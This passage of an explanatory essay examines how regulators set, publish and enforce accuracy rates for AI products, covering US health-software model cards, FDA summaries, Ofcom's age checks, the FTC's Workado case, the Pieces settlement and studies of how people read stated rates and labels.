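Once a company's sales depend on a figure, its engineers will work towards that figure. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. If a minimum covers sensitivity alone, an AI company can meet it without cheating by lowering the cut-off at which its product flags a case, leaving hospitals to deal with the false alarms.

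There is little public evidence of either gaming or good behaviour under the four rules. Virginia's police hardly used the technology. The IDx-DR goals applied to a single trial with outside reference answers, which left few opportunities for gaming. China's rule looks the easiest to game, because providers can write their own questions.

A well-designed minimum can prevent the simplest ways of gaming the test. The expected-harm rule counts both kinds of error, so a company gains from moving the cut-off only if that reduces harm. Testing on fresh random cases, as Nessler and colleagues call for, and on hidden cases, as NIST does, makes it harder to tune a product to the test. A field check about a year after launch would catch products that do well only in the laboratory.

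Certifiers would also have to change how they work. Two of the experts in Fresz and colleagues' paper said that certification so far checks whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements, but has no process for checking that the evidence is correct. If certifiers applied a minimum rate this way, they would check only that a company had reported a high enough rate.

Once a product meets the minimum rate, the company has little reason to improve it unless buyers can also see its actual rate.

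### When figures get old

A minimum accuracy rate that is demanding today may be trivial in three years, and laws are slow to change. Virginia's law referred to NIST's "Face Recognition Vendor Test", although NIST renamed the programme in 2023. Software changes faster than laws do. The Virginia State Police told the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services that its face-recognition algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance. The Virginia Department of General Services told police to confirm with the vendor that they were using the approved version, but an update could replace that version within days of the check.

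FIDO's approach is better suited to changing requirements, because an industry body can revise them every year or two without asking a legislature, and can cover a new kind of attack when criminals start using it. But the companies that have to meet the limits also help write them. A legislature could instead fix the method for calculating the minimum in law, including the cost ratio, and have an agency recalculate the figure.

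Under the expected-harm rule, the required minimum rises as practice improves. Suppose hospitals adopt a system that finds 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 495 healthy ones, and this becomes present practice. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the next product with a specificity of 90% will need a sensitivity of 95%, up from 85% for the first one.

This protects patients from a step backwards, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market, because they have to beat the established product from the start. A regulator would also have to decide what to do with older systems that passed under the old figure. Withdrawing them at once could leave hospitals with no system to use, so the regulator would probably have to give their makers time to meet the new figure.

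### Useful systems that fail

A minimum can keep out a system that would have done some good. If a regulator had adopted the strict limit that the Copenhagen hospital staff wanted for AI, patients in places without enough radiologists might have waited longer without any gain in accuracy.

Comparing a system with present practice prevents that mistake, but present practice varies from place to place. Suppose again that the software has 90% specificity, and that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Where doctors find 80% of ill people with 95% specificity, the software would do more harm than the doctors even if it found every ill person. In a region where nobody screens for the illness, all 100 ill people go unnoticed, and using the software would do less harm than not screening even if it found only 50 of them. A national minimum based on the best hospitals would keep the software out of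 the region that needs it most.

The regulator could set a lower minimum for places with no existing service, as long as this does not become an excuse for giving poorer regions worse care indefinitely. An expiry date would help prevent that.

The minimum could also apply to the whole service, not just the software. Suppose the software finds 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 990 healthy ones. A nurse reviews every alarm, correctly dismisses half of the false ones and mistakenly dismisses two of the real ones. Together they find 88 ill people and wrongly flag 495 healthy ones. That is eight more ill people than the doctors find now, with no more false alarms, so the service passes however people weigh the two kinds of error. But the nurse has to do 1,080 reviews, which the calculation doesn't include. A hospital short of nurses might reasonably decide that their time is better used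 elsewhere.

Some good systems will also fail by chance, especially if their makers can afford only small tests. If a product narrowly fails, a regulator could allow a few hospitals to use it for a fixed period, with a doctor checking its results, and decide again when there are more cases. NICE has done something like this with the skin-cancer system DERM, which the health service in England may use while more evidence is collected.

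## Rules that require publication, and action against false rates

A regulator can avoid most arguments about where to set a minimum by making companies publish their accuracy rates and letting buyers decide what is good enough. A hospital with few radiologists might accept a system that a large teaching hospital would reject. The EU AI Act partly follows this idea by requiring that accuracy be declared in the instructions for use. The approach works only if companies publish figures that buyers can use and somebody acts when the figures are false.

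### The US rule for health software

Most American hospitals keep patients' records in federally certified software; 96% did in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme. In January 2024 ONC issued a rule, HTI-1, that added a disclosure requirement for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts.

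Since January 2025, developers who supply such a tool with certified software have had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule. The facts include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its training data, how its developers validated it and how well it performs. People in the industry call this list a "model card".

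HTI-1 sets no minimum performance. It also lets a developer mark some items as unavailable, including the results of outside validation. Part of the card for an imaginary sepsis tool might read:

- Performance on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data: area under the curve 0.86.
- Performance on patients from other hospitals: not available.
- Who carried out outside testing: not available.

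A hospital that read this would learn that it had no evidence about patients like its own, which would have been useful to know about Epic's first sepsis model.

The duty is about to end because a new ONC rule, HTI-5, removes the model cards and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC backed down from its proposal on basic privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but not on the model cards.

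Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. When ONC first proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

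The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever. The estimate covers all the changes in HTI-5, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

A large majority of those who commented on the model cards wanted to keep them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose software and check its safety, not doctors treating patients. ONC's evidence is about clinicians, so it doesn't address this point. A committee may read a card only once, before buying the software, but that reading could affect thousands of patients. Still, nobody seems to have published evidence that the cards helped committees choose better. ONC proposed to abolish the cards after less than a year in force, which left little time to find out.

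The appeal to the discrimination rule is also weaker than it looks. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the disclosures as information that would help clinicians comply with that rule. Clinicians must still comply, but they will have less information to help them. The FDA's device reviews do not replace the disclosures, because they don't cover many of the tools inside patient-record software.

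The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software's makers, said it was still evaluating HTI-5 but expected several of the changes to help developers and healthcare providers. Its statement does not mention model cards.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who could test the tool.

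### What the public can read about medical devices

For tools that do count as medical devices, the FDA can get performance figures to readers through the labelling, which in US device law includes the manual, or through a summary that it posts online after it clears a device.

The labelling rules depend on the type of device. For software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, the manual must describe the test methods and the data, and give the results with their margins of error. It must also break the results down by factors that could affect them, such as the stage of the disease and the make of scanner. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would extend this approach to AI devices generally. It recommends stating performance for different groups of patients and includes a sample model card. Such guidance does not bind companies, though most pay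 close attention to it.

The online summaries contain much less. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

| Information | Summaries that gave it, of 691 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53% |
| Size of the training set | 323 | 47% |
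| Sensitivity | 166 | 24% |
| Specificity | 152 | 22% |
| Demographic information | 31 | 4% |

In *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, Mehta, Komanduri and colleagues (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices out of 17 for what they disclosed, and the average was 3.3. More than half gave no performance measure. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good practice in 2021, which suggests that principles alone achieve little.

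These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Sensitivity means little for software that sharpens an image or measures the size of a heart, so some of the missing figures would not have applied. A figure missing from the summary may also be in the manual, which the hospital gets but the patient does not. The FDA has usually seen more than the hospital or the patient, because it judges a device on the maker's full submission, sometimes against goals the maker set before its trial.

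The missing demographic information is harder to excuse. Of the 691 summaries, 660 did not show whether the test included young people. The quality of the evidence is also a problem, and publishing every test result would not improve it. Fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices had support from randomised trials, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

### Ofcom's age checks

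The UK's Online Safety Act requires websites that show pornography to use "highly effective" checks to keep children out. In guidance published in January 2025, Ofcom, the communications regulator, said these checks must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Technical accuracy means how well the method determines a person's age in laboratory conditions, and robustness means how well it does so in unexpected or real conditions.

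Ofcom expects companies to have a method tested against suitable measures, but it does not say what score is good enough. It considered a figure such as 99% but decided against one for now because it thought testing methods, industry standards and independent research had to develop further first. It left open whether to add figures later.

A single minimum accuracy rate would be easy to get wrong. Many sites use software that estimates a user's age from a photograph of their face. In an invented example, a company tests such software on 900 adults over 30 and 100 people aged 16 or 17. The software recognises every adult but accepts 40 of the teenagers as adults. It is 96% accurate overall, but it lets in 40% of the people it is meant to stop. Testing it on ten-year-olds instead of teenagers would give a much better result but be almost as uninformative. A useful minimum would have to specify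 the ages of the people tested, and probably set a separate limit on how many adults the software may turn away.

Ofcom's guidance addresses part of this by suggesting a "challenge age". A site might admit only people the software judges to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for another form of proof. The challenge age is an operating point like those in medical screening. Raising it keeps out more 17-year-olds, but also means that more 22-year-olds have to provide further proof.

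Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation objected that companies cannot tell in advance whether they comply. A company can buy an age check in good faith and learn only during an investigation that Ofcom does not think it effective enough. The fine can be up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A careful company may therefore buy a stricter check than it needs, while a careless one can argue that its weak check was good enough. The vagueness also benefits the supplier with the cheapest and least accurate product.

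The first failures came from people evading the checks rather than from low laboratory accuracy. Soon after the rules took full effect in July 2025, people got past face checks on the chat service Discord by showing the camera a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Others avoided the checks entirely by using virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. A 99% minimum for laboratory accuracy would not have stopped either group. This supports Ofcom's decision to ask for robustness as well as accuracy, though a regulator could set figures for both.

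The public learns little from these rules. Companies that publish pornography themselves must post a summary of which kinds of age check they use and how, but they don't have to include the error rate. The rules thus require measurement but set no numerical minimum and don't require the rate to be published, so a parent can't look up how often a 15-year-old gets through.

The Act does require Ofcom to report on how companies have used age checks and how effective the checks have been. Those reports could supply the evidence that Ofcom said it lacked, particularly if they include results for people within a year or two of 18.

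### Workado's 98%

Many companies advertise an accuracy rate even where no law makes them publish one. Consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive claims, is the main check on these figures.

Workado, an American company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or a program had written a text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, filed a complaint. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

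The tool scored low because its model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, though Workado had told customers it was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. According to CyberScoop, Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, and did not build, train or adjust it. Workado also had not tested whether the tool was as accurate on marketing copy and other plain writing, which its customers usually submitted, according to the complaint as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025).

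Descriptions of the 53% differ. The FTC presents it as accuracy on general-purpose text, while Truth in Advertising presents it as the share of AI-written text that the model recognised, which would be its sensitivity. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* reports that an FTC official said the product did "no better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair if the 53% covers human and AI texts in equal numbers. It could be unfair if the 53% is a sensitivity, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human-written texts, and the tool may have flagged far fewer. The 98% was badly wrong on either reading, but a regulator that corrects a misleading percentage can still leave readers unsure what its own percentage means.

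The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim. It must keep that evidence, write to customers about the case, and send the FTC compliance reports for several years. The order imposed no fine.

The order also does not require Workado to publish the 53% result or run a new test. The company can comply by saying nothing about accuracy, and it can keep selling the tool. People who bought it before the order should have received a letter, but a new customer would have to know about the case to find the test result.

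The case was also slow. Some of the disputed claims were on Workado's website in October 2023, almost two years before the final order. Teachers and editors may have used the tool against honest writers throughout that time.

### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that gives hospital staff written summaries of their patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000.

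The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately.

Unlike the FTC, the Attorney General published no competing test result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure was wrong, or by how much. But there is good reason to doubt it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, this would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could use software for the first pass, but it would then need to show that the software rarely misses a severe hallucination.

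The word "severe" makes the rate even harder to check. Suppose a program invents something in one summary out of 50, and its maker counts an invention as severe only if it would probably have injured the patient and no clinician caught it. The severe rate could then be tiny even though a doctor would see a false statement every few days.

Under the settlement, for five years, if Pieces advertises a measure of its products' performance, it has to explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces also has to tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses of its products, but it paid no penalty.

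These terms are more useful to a buyer than Workado's, because a hospital that reads Pieces' next advertisement should be able to see what counts as a severe hallucination and decide whether it agrees with that definition. But like Workado's, the terms apply only if the company chooses to publish a figure, and they bind only Pieces.

### What publication achieves

A published figure is valuable mainly because others can prove it false if it is wrong. Workado promised 98% on all types of text, so a single test on ordinary writing refuted it. If it had called its tool "highly reliable", the FTC would have had a harder case. Pieces' rate was as precise as Workado's but much harder to refute, because nobody could repeat the measurement without the company's definition. A publication rule should therefore require the definition and the test method along with the number.

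The publication rules tried so far help buyers compare products less than their supporters hope. HTI-1 required each developer to show its model cards to its own users inside its product, so a hospital choosing between two sepsis tools would have had to ask both companies. The FDA publishes all its summaries in one place, but three-quarters of those in Lin and colleagues' review gave no figure for sensitivity. Buyers could compare products only if a rule specified which figures developers must report and put the results in one database.

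Regulators sometimes hold figures that they do not publish. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to these records, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Patients would want to know this, since the companies that supply the software earn part of their fee from the money that denials save. It is not quite an error rate, though, because software that passes doubtful requests to a person may be working as intended. The officials running the pilot had also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies without announcing it.

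A duty to publish can also push companies to test, but only if leaving out a result makes them look bad. HTI-1 tried to create this pressure by requiring developers with no outside validation to say so openly. The FDA's summaries don't create it, because when a summary omits sensitivity, a reader can't tell whether the maker measured it. A rule requiring the words "not tested" in such gaps would fix this.

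### What it costs

A company that must publish a number will look for a flattering one. A detector trained on scholarly abstracts may do very well on them. If it were right about 98% of abstracts and 53% of everything else, and one in ten of a typical customer's texts were an abstract, that customer would see an accuracy of 57.5%. Workado went wrong by extending its claim to all text. A claim of 98% "on academic abstracts" might have been true, but most buyers would still have misunderstood it. To prevent this, the rule should specify the test cases, as a standard for each field could, rather than let the seller choose them.

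Companies also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This objection has some merit for parts of the HTI-1 model card, because a detailed account of the training data could help a competitor. But it is a very weak argument against publishing an error rate, which shows how well a product works and almost nothing about how the company built it. Fuller disclosure by Workado would mainly have revealed that it was selling access to a model anyone could download.

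The most serious drawback of acting against false rates is that a company can get into legal trouble for publishing a figure but usually not for publishing nothing. Pieces signed a settlement even though it said its figure was right. A lawyer advising one of its competitors in 2024 might well have told the competitor to remove every percentage from its website. Small companies have the most reason to follow such advice because they can't afford a large test or a long dispute with a regulator.

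Neither case shows a regulator punishing an honest mistake. The FTC acted against a company that had not tested its product on the kind of text its customers submitted, and both companies may still publish figures they can support. Enforcement can also help careful companies. The FTC official who made the coin-toss remark also said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers, since a detector truthfully advertised as 85% accurate looks worse than one falsely advertised as 98% accurate.

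A duty to publish that covered every seller would remove most of the advantage of not publishing an accuracy rate. Legislators could also protect a company that publishes the result of a properly described test from being held liable merely because the product later does worse in a hospital with different patients. They would have to word this protection carefully so that it does not cover a company that tests its product on one kind of text and advertises the result for all kinds.

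## How people use a stated rate

Requiring companies to publish accuracy rates helps buyers only if they choose better when they can see a rate. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 330 people. Participants earned about 10 pence for each right answer and could use their own judgement or choose from a set of AI systems, some of which were very bad.

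### A market with bad systems in it

The experiment borrows an idea from the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described what happens when sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where a bad one is called a "lemon" in American slang. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are lemons worth $2,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer about $6,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the share of lemons rises and buyers offer even less, until only lemons are for sale.

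The same could happen with AI systems, because buyers see the maker's marketing but not its test results. Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed and studied only what buyers do.

Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a poor one 15%. Based on earlier research, the experimenters expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and then got a new set of ten systems.

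Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system, either about 90% or about 65%. All the good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones. This imitates a real problem, since a system can have high benchmark accuracy and still do badly in use. Another 30 people, all choosing from pools with nine poor systems, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which revealed the poor ones.

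### How far to believe a high score

A buyer who sees a high score wants to know how likely the system is to be good:

chance that a high-scoring system is good = good systems ÷ (good systems + poor systems with a high score)

With three poor systems in the pool, seven good systems and one poor one have a high score, so the chance that a high-scoring system is good is 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5%. The last two columns of the table combine these chances with the systems' real accuracy.

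| Poor systems, of ten | High scorers: good | High scorers: poor | Chance that a high scorer is good | Accuracy if you pick any system | Accuracy if you pick a high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 22.5% | 34% |

The score is 90% in every row, but it is much less credible in the last one. Someone who is right 55% of the time when working alone should delegate in the first pool with or without scores, in the second pool only with scores, and in the third pool not at all.

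The paper is inconsistent on whether participants who saw scores also knew how many systems were poor. They could have worked it out, because the experimenters told them that a third of poor systems score high, so six low scores in a pool mean nine poor systems. Probably few participants did that sum, and few real buyers would think of it, but the reasoning is useful. If most products in a market have bad scores, a buyer should be more suspicious of the good scores too.

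### What the participants did

Seeing the scores gave people about 1.2 more right answers in every ten decisions when the pool had three poor systems, and about 0.8 more when it had six. With nine, the gain was only about 0.3, which could have been chance.

The gain came from choosing better systems. People who saw scores delegated about as often as people who didn't, and both groups adjusted too little to the quality of the pool. Together they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were, even though the systems they chose from that last pool would probably get the decisions wrong.

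When asked how many of the ten systems were poor, participants guessed too high when three were and too low when six or nine were. Their guesses did not improve much over the session, even though they got feedback after every decision, which hardly any real users of AI get.

The 30 people who also saw the data rating could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they would have by delegating every decision. They still got three more right in every ten decisions than people in the same pool who saw no information. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but the experiment did not measure any of these. The group was also small, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will use a good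 system just because a certificate shows that it is good.

The size of the benefit won't carry over to real products. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, and anyone who noticed could reverse its answers and be right 85% of the time. A poor real product is more likely to be right 70% of the time when its maker promises 90%. Choosing such a product does less damage, but the mistake is also harder to notice.

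The pool with nine poor systems also shows a weakness of minimum rates. Suppose a regulator banned every system that scored below 80%. The ban would remove the six low scorers and leave one good system and three poor ones, so a high-scoring system would still have only a 25% chance of being good. The ban would protect careless buyers but would not help buyers who already avoided low-scoring systems. If a check in real use then caught two of the three remaining poor systems, the chance would rise to 50%.

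### Stated accuracy against experience

Once people start using a system, they can compare its stated rate with their own experience. The classic study is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach. They ran randomised experiments in which lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The researchers measured trust by how often people changed their answer to match the model's, and by asking them. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. The finding is still relevant, though the models of 2019 are long out of date, because it concerns how people behave.

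In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users treated trust and perceived accuracy as nearly the same thing. Participants rated how far they trusted each of 15 predictions by an AI system and how accurate they thought it was. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. So a stated rate is relevant to what people mean by trust, but every mistake they see also affects how accurate they think the system is.

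A certificate can make those mistakes more disappointing. In a 2026 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a second-hand summary, *Certified But Imperfect*, on the website of OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting.

Before using the system, people trusted it more if it had a certificate (an average of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). This fits the Swiss survey better than it fits Wischnewski and colleagues' earlier finding that trust seals mostly made no difference. After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. But an unreliable system fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, and this reduced their trust in it.

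The certificate also had a benefit for people with an unreliable system. Those who had seen it were better at following the system's advice when the advice was right. People who have caught a system making several mistakes may stop listening to it altogether, and the certificate may have given some of them a reason to keep considering its answers.

A stated rate might make a system's mistakes less disappointing. A laboratory worker who has read "wrong in 10 of every 100 samples" has less reason to feel cheated by the third mistake than one who has seen only a seal. But if the rate comes from an easy test and the system does worse in the laboratory, stating it could increase the disappointment, because the worker was expecting a specific rate that the system doesn't meet.

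### One mistake in fourteen

People also don't count mistakes the way an accuracy rate does. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, along with an AI system's verdict on every image. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social-media moderators protecting children. Most saw exactly one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless, while a comparison group saw none. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was, as judged by a separate group of 117 people, and whether it came first, last or at a random point. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

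Every participant who saw a mistake saw a system that was right 13 times out of 14, or about 93%. Yet their average trust was 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

People forgave a mistake more easily when it came at the start, particularly in the social-media role. One person who saw the system fail on the first image wrote that it had gone from a bad tool to a surprisingly good one. In the military role, some people stayed wary after a serious early mistake no matter how well the system did afterwards.

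The results are less solid than the averages suggest. The differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military role. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistakes, severity and timing still each had an effect, but the evidence that a late and serious mistake was especially harmful fell short of the usual standard. The study also does not cover missed threats, which people may judge quite differently.

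Giving extra weight to the last image is a poor way to judge a system, and even without that bias, 14 images are far too few. If a system makes one mistake in 14, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 66% to 99.8%. A system that is right only 90% of the time has a 23% chance of making no mistakes in 14 tries. A buyer should therefore trust a stated rate from 3,000 properly chosen cases much more than a demonstration, especially since the salesperson may have chosen the order of the images. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could deliberately arrange a system's outputs so that the session ends well.

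Giving extra weight to serious mistakes is more reasonable, and it is another argument for reporting them on a separate line of a label.

### Four decimal places and a letter grade

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed prototype AI labels to 16 people and interviewed them about what they saw. The labels imitate the energy labels on European washing machines, with a colour-coded letter grade at the top and four measurements below. These are the two that the interviewees compared, both for models that recognise what is in a photograph:

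| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2031% | 81.2765% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images ("robustness") | 59.2768% | 68.4251% |
| Running time | 1.28563 s | 2.35168 s |
| Energy per image | 608.827 mWs | 1.64121 Ws |

The model with the A makes almost twice as many mistakes as the model with the C (37 in every 100 photographs against 19). It gets the better grade because the grade combines accuracy with speed and energy use. Fischer and colleagues designed the labels partly to draw attention to energy use, so the grade works as intended. But someone who cared mainly about accuracy and read only the letter would choose the wrong model.

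Even a test on 50,000 photographs would leave a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so most of the digits after the decimal point in the accuracy figures are meaningless. The energy figures use different units. A hurried reader could easily think that the model listed at 608.827 uses more energy than the one listed at 1.64121, when the second uses 2.7 times as much.

Interviewees liked the labels' simplicity. One compared reading them to shopping for a washing machine, and another said the label helped him decide immediately. But many were confused by the details. The researchers counted 18 comments showing confusion about robustness, 15 about accuracy and 20 about how the overall grade was put together. One person took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely hallucinates. Several noticed only after seeing the second label that the small icons were coloured, which suggests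 that a label is easier to read next to another one.

All 16 interviewees had at least a general idea of AI, and most had built or trained models. Nobody without any knowledge of AI had applied. Five had worked with one of the researchers. If this group struggled with "accuracy", patients and job applicants probably would too. But interviews only show what people say about a label, not whether they would choose well with it.

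The labels also changed what people talked about. When interviewees described their work in general, they talked about the quality of results much more than about energy. With the labels in front of them, they mentioned energy use and accuracy equally often. Similarly, a certificate that prints an accuracy rate but leaves out privacy will probably lead some buyers to think less about privacy.

The people Fischer and colleagues interviewed suggested a second page explaining the measurements, and several liked the idea of setting the weights behind the grade themselves. A grade on a public certificate should cover only one thing, because a patient handed a leaflet can't set the weights as a large company choosing a model could.

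Text labels may work as well as graphic ones. In an earlier study of data-privacy labels for AI products, Pfeuffer compared a traffic-light design with a text version of the same information. Both conveyed the difference between good and bad products about equally well. People trusted products with the text label more overall, but they would pay more for products with the traffic-light label and said it was easier to process.

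### Counts instead of percentages

Few patients flagged by a screening system could use percentages to work out how likely they are to be ill. Psychologists have found that people do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of people in a group that show rare and common cases in their actual proportions.

In the screening example from the first section, a patient would read that among 10,000 people the system flags 90 who are ill and 495 who are healthy. She just has to add the two numbers to see that only 90 of the 585 people flagged are ill. The counts already include the base rate, so she can't forget to account for it.

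In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems. The doctors got 10% right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. In a meta-analysis of 35 articles, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a similar pattern but lower scores, with about 4% right using percentages and 24% using natural frequencies.

That is a large improvement, but three-quarters of the answers were still wrong, so a label should also give the total, as the sample label for the screening system did.

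Writing "5 in 100" instead of "5%" does not achieve this by itself, because it is still a single rate with no base rate. It may be easier to picture, but the results above come from problems in which people had to combine several figures. A label that uses "in 100" should use it for every rate, because some readers will think "1 in 25" is a bigger risk than "1 in 20".

### A misleading label, rewritten

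Suppose a school is considering software that detects essays written by AI. The maker tested it on 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by students. The software flagged 80 of the AI essays and 18 of the students' own. It was right about 962 essays, so the label reads:

> CERTIFIED AI DETECTOR. GRADE A. 96.2000% ACCURATE.

A teacher who reads this and then sees a flagged essay may well be too confident that the student cheated. Students had written 18 of the 98 flagged essays themselves, or nearly one in five. At a school where AI wrote only 20 of every 1,000 essays, the software would flag about 16 of those and 20 honest ones, so most of the accusations would be false.

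Here is a version that follows the evidence better:

Version 4 of the essay checker makes mistakes, so a flag does not prove that a student cheated. In a test on 1,000 essays, 100 by AI and 900 by students, it flagged 98, of which 80 were by AI and 18 were by students. It missed the other 20 AI essays. It wrongly flagged 9 of 150 essays by students writing in a second language. Where AI essays are rarer than in this test, a larger share of its flags will be wrong. An independent laboratory ran the test in March 2026, and the checker's accuracy has not yet been measured in schools.

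The warning and the 18 students come first because this version is much longer than the original, and a busy teacher may not read to the end. The letter grade is gone because it adds no information beyond the counts.

Researchers have tested very little of this on AI certificates. The table shows where the support for each part comes from.

| Part of the label | Support | What nobody seems to have tested |
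|---|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong flags | Experiments with natural frequencies, many of them on medical problems | Whether teachers or patients reading an AI certificate understand them better |
| No letter grade or decimals | Interviews by Fischer and colleagues with 16 practitioners | Whether lay people choose better without them |
| Warning that the software makes mistakes | The finding that certificates can raise expectations too high | Whether a warning lowers expectations by the right amount |
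| "Not yet measured in schools" | Erlei and colleagues' participants avoided poor systems when they could see a data rating | Whether a sentence works as well as a simple rating |
| Separate line for second-language students | The way averages hide differences between groups | Whether readers apply the line to the right students |
| Name of the tester | Surveys in which people cared a great deal about who issued an AI certificate | Whether the name matters as much when there are also figures to read |

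Erlei and colleagues' participants could compare ten products quickly because each had a single score. Comparing ten labels like the one above would take longer, even if a laboratory had tested all ten products on the same essays. A school choosing a product might need a short table with one or two figures for each, while a teacher looking at a flagged essay needs the full label. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting such information next to the AI's advice rather than in a separate document, so the software could show the line about the 98 flagged essays every time it flags an essay.

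Researchers could test the label cheaply by showing one group of people the old label and another the new one, telling both that the software has flagged a student's essay, and asking how many of every 100 flagged students wrote their own essays. They could then ask what the school should do next, because a reader might get the number right and still want to punish the student. About 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise in correct answers from 30% to 50%.
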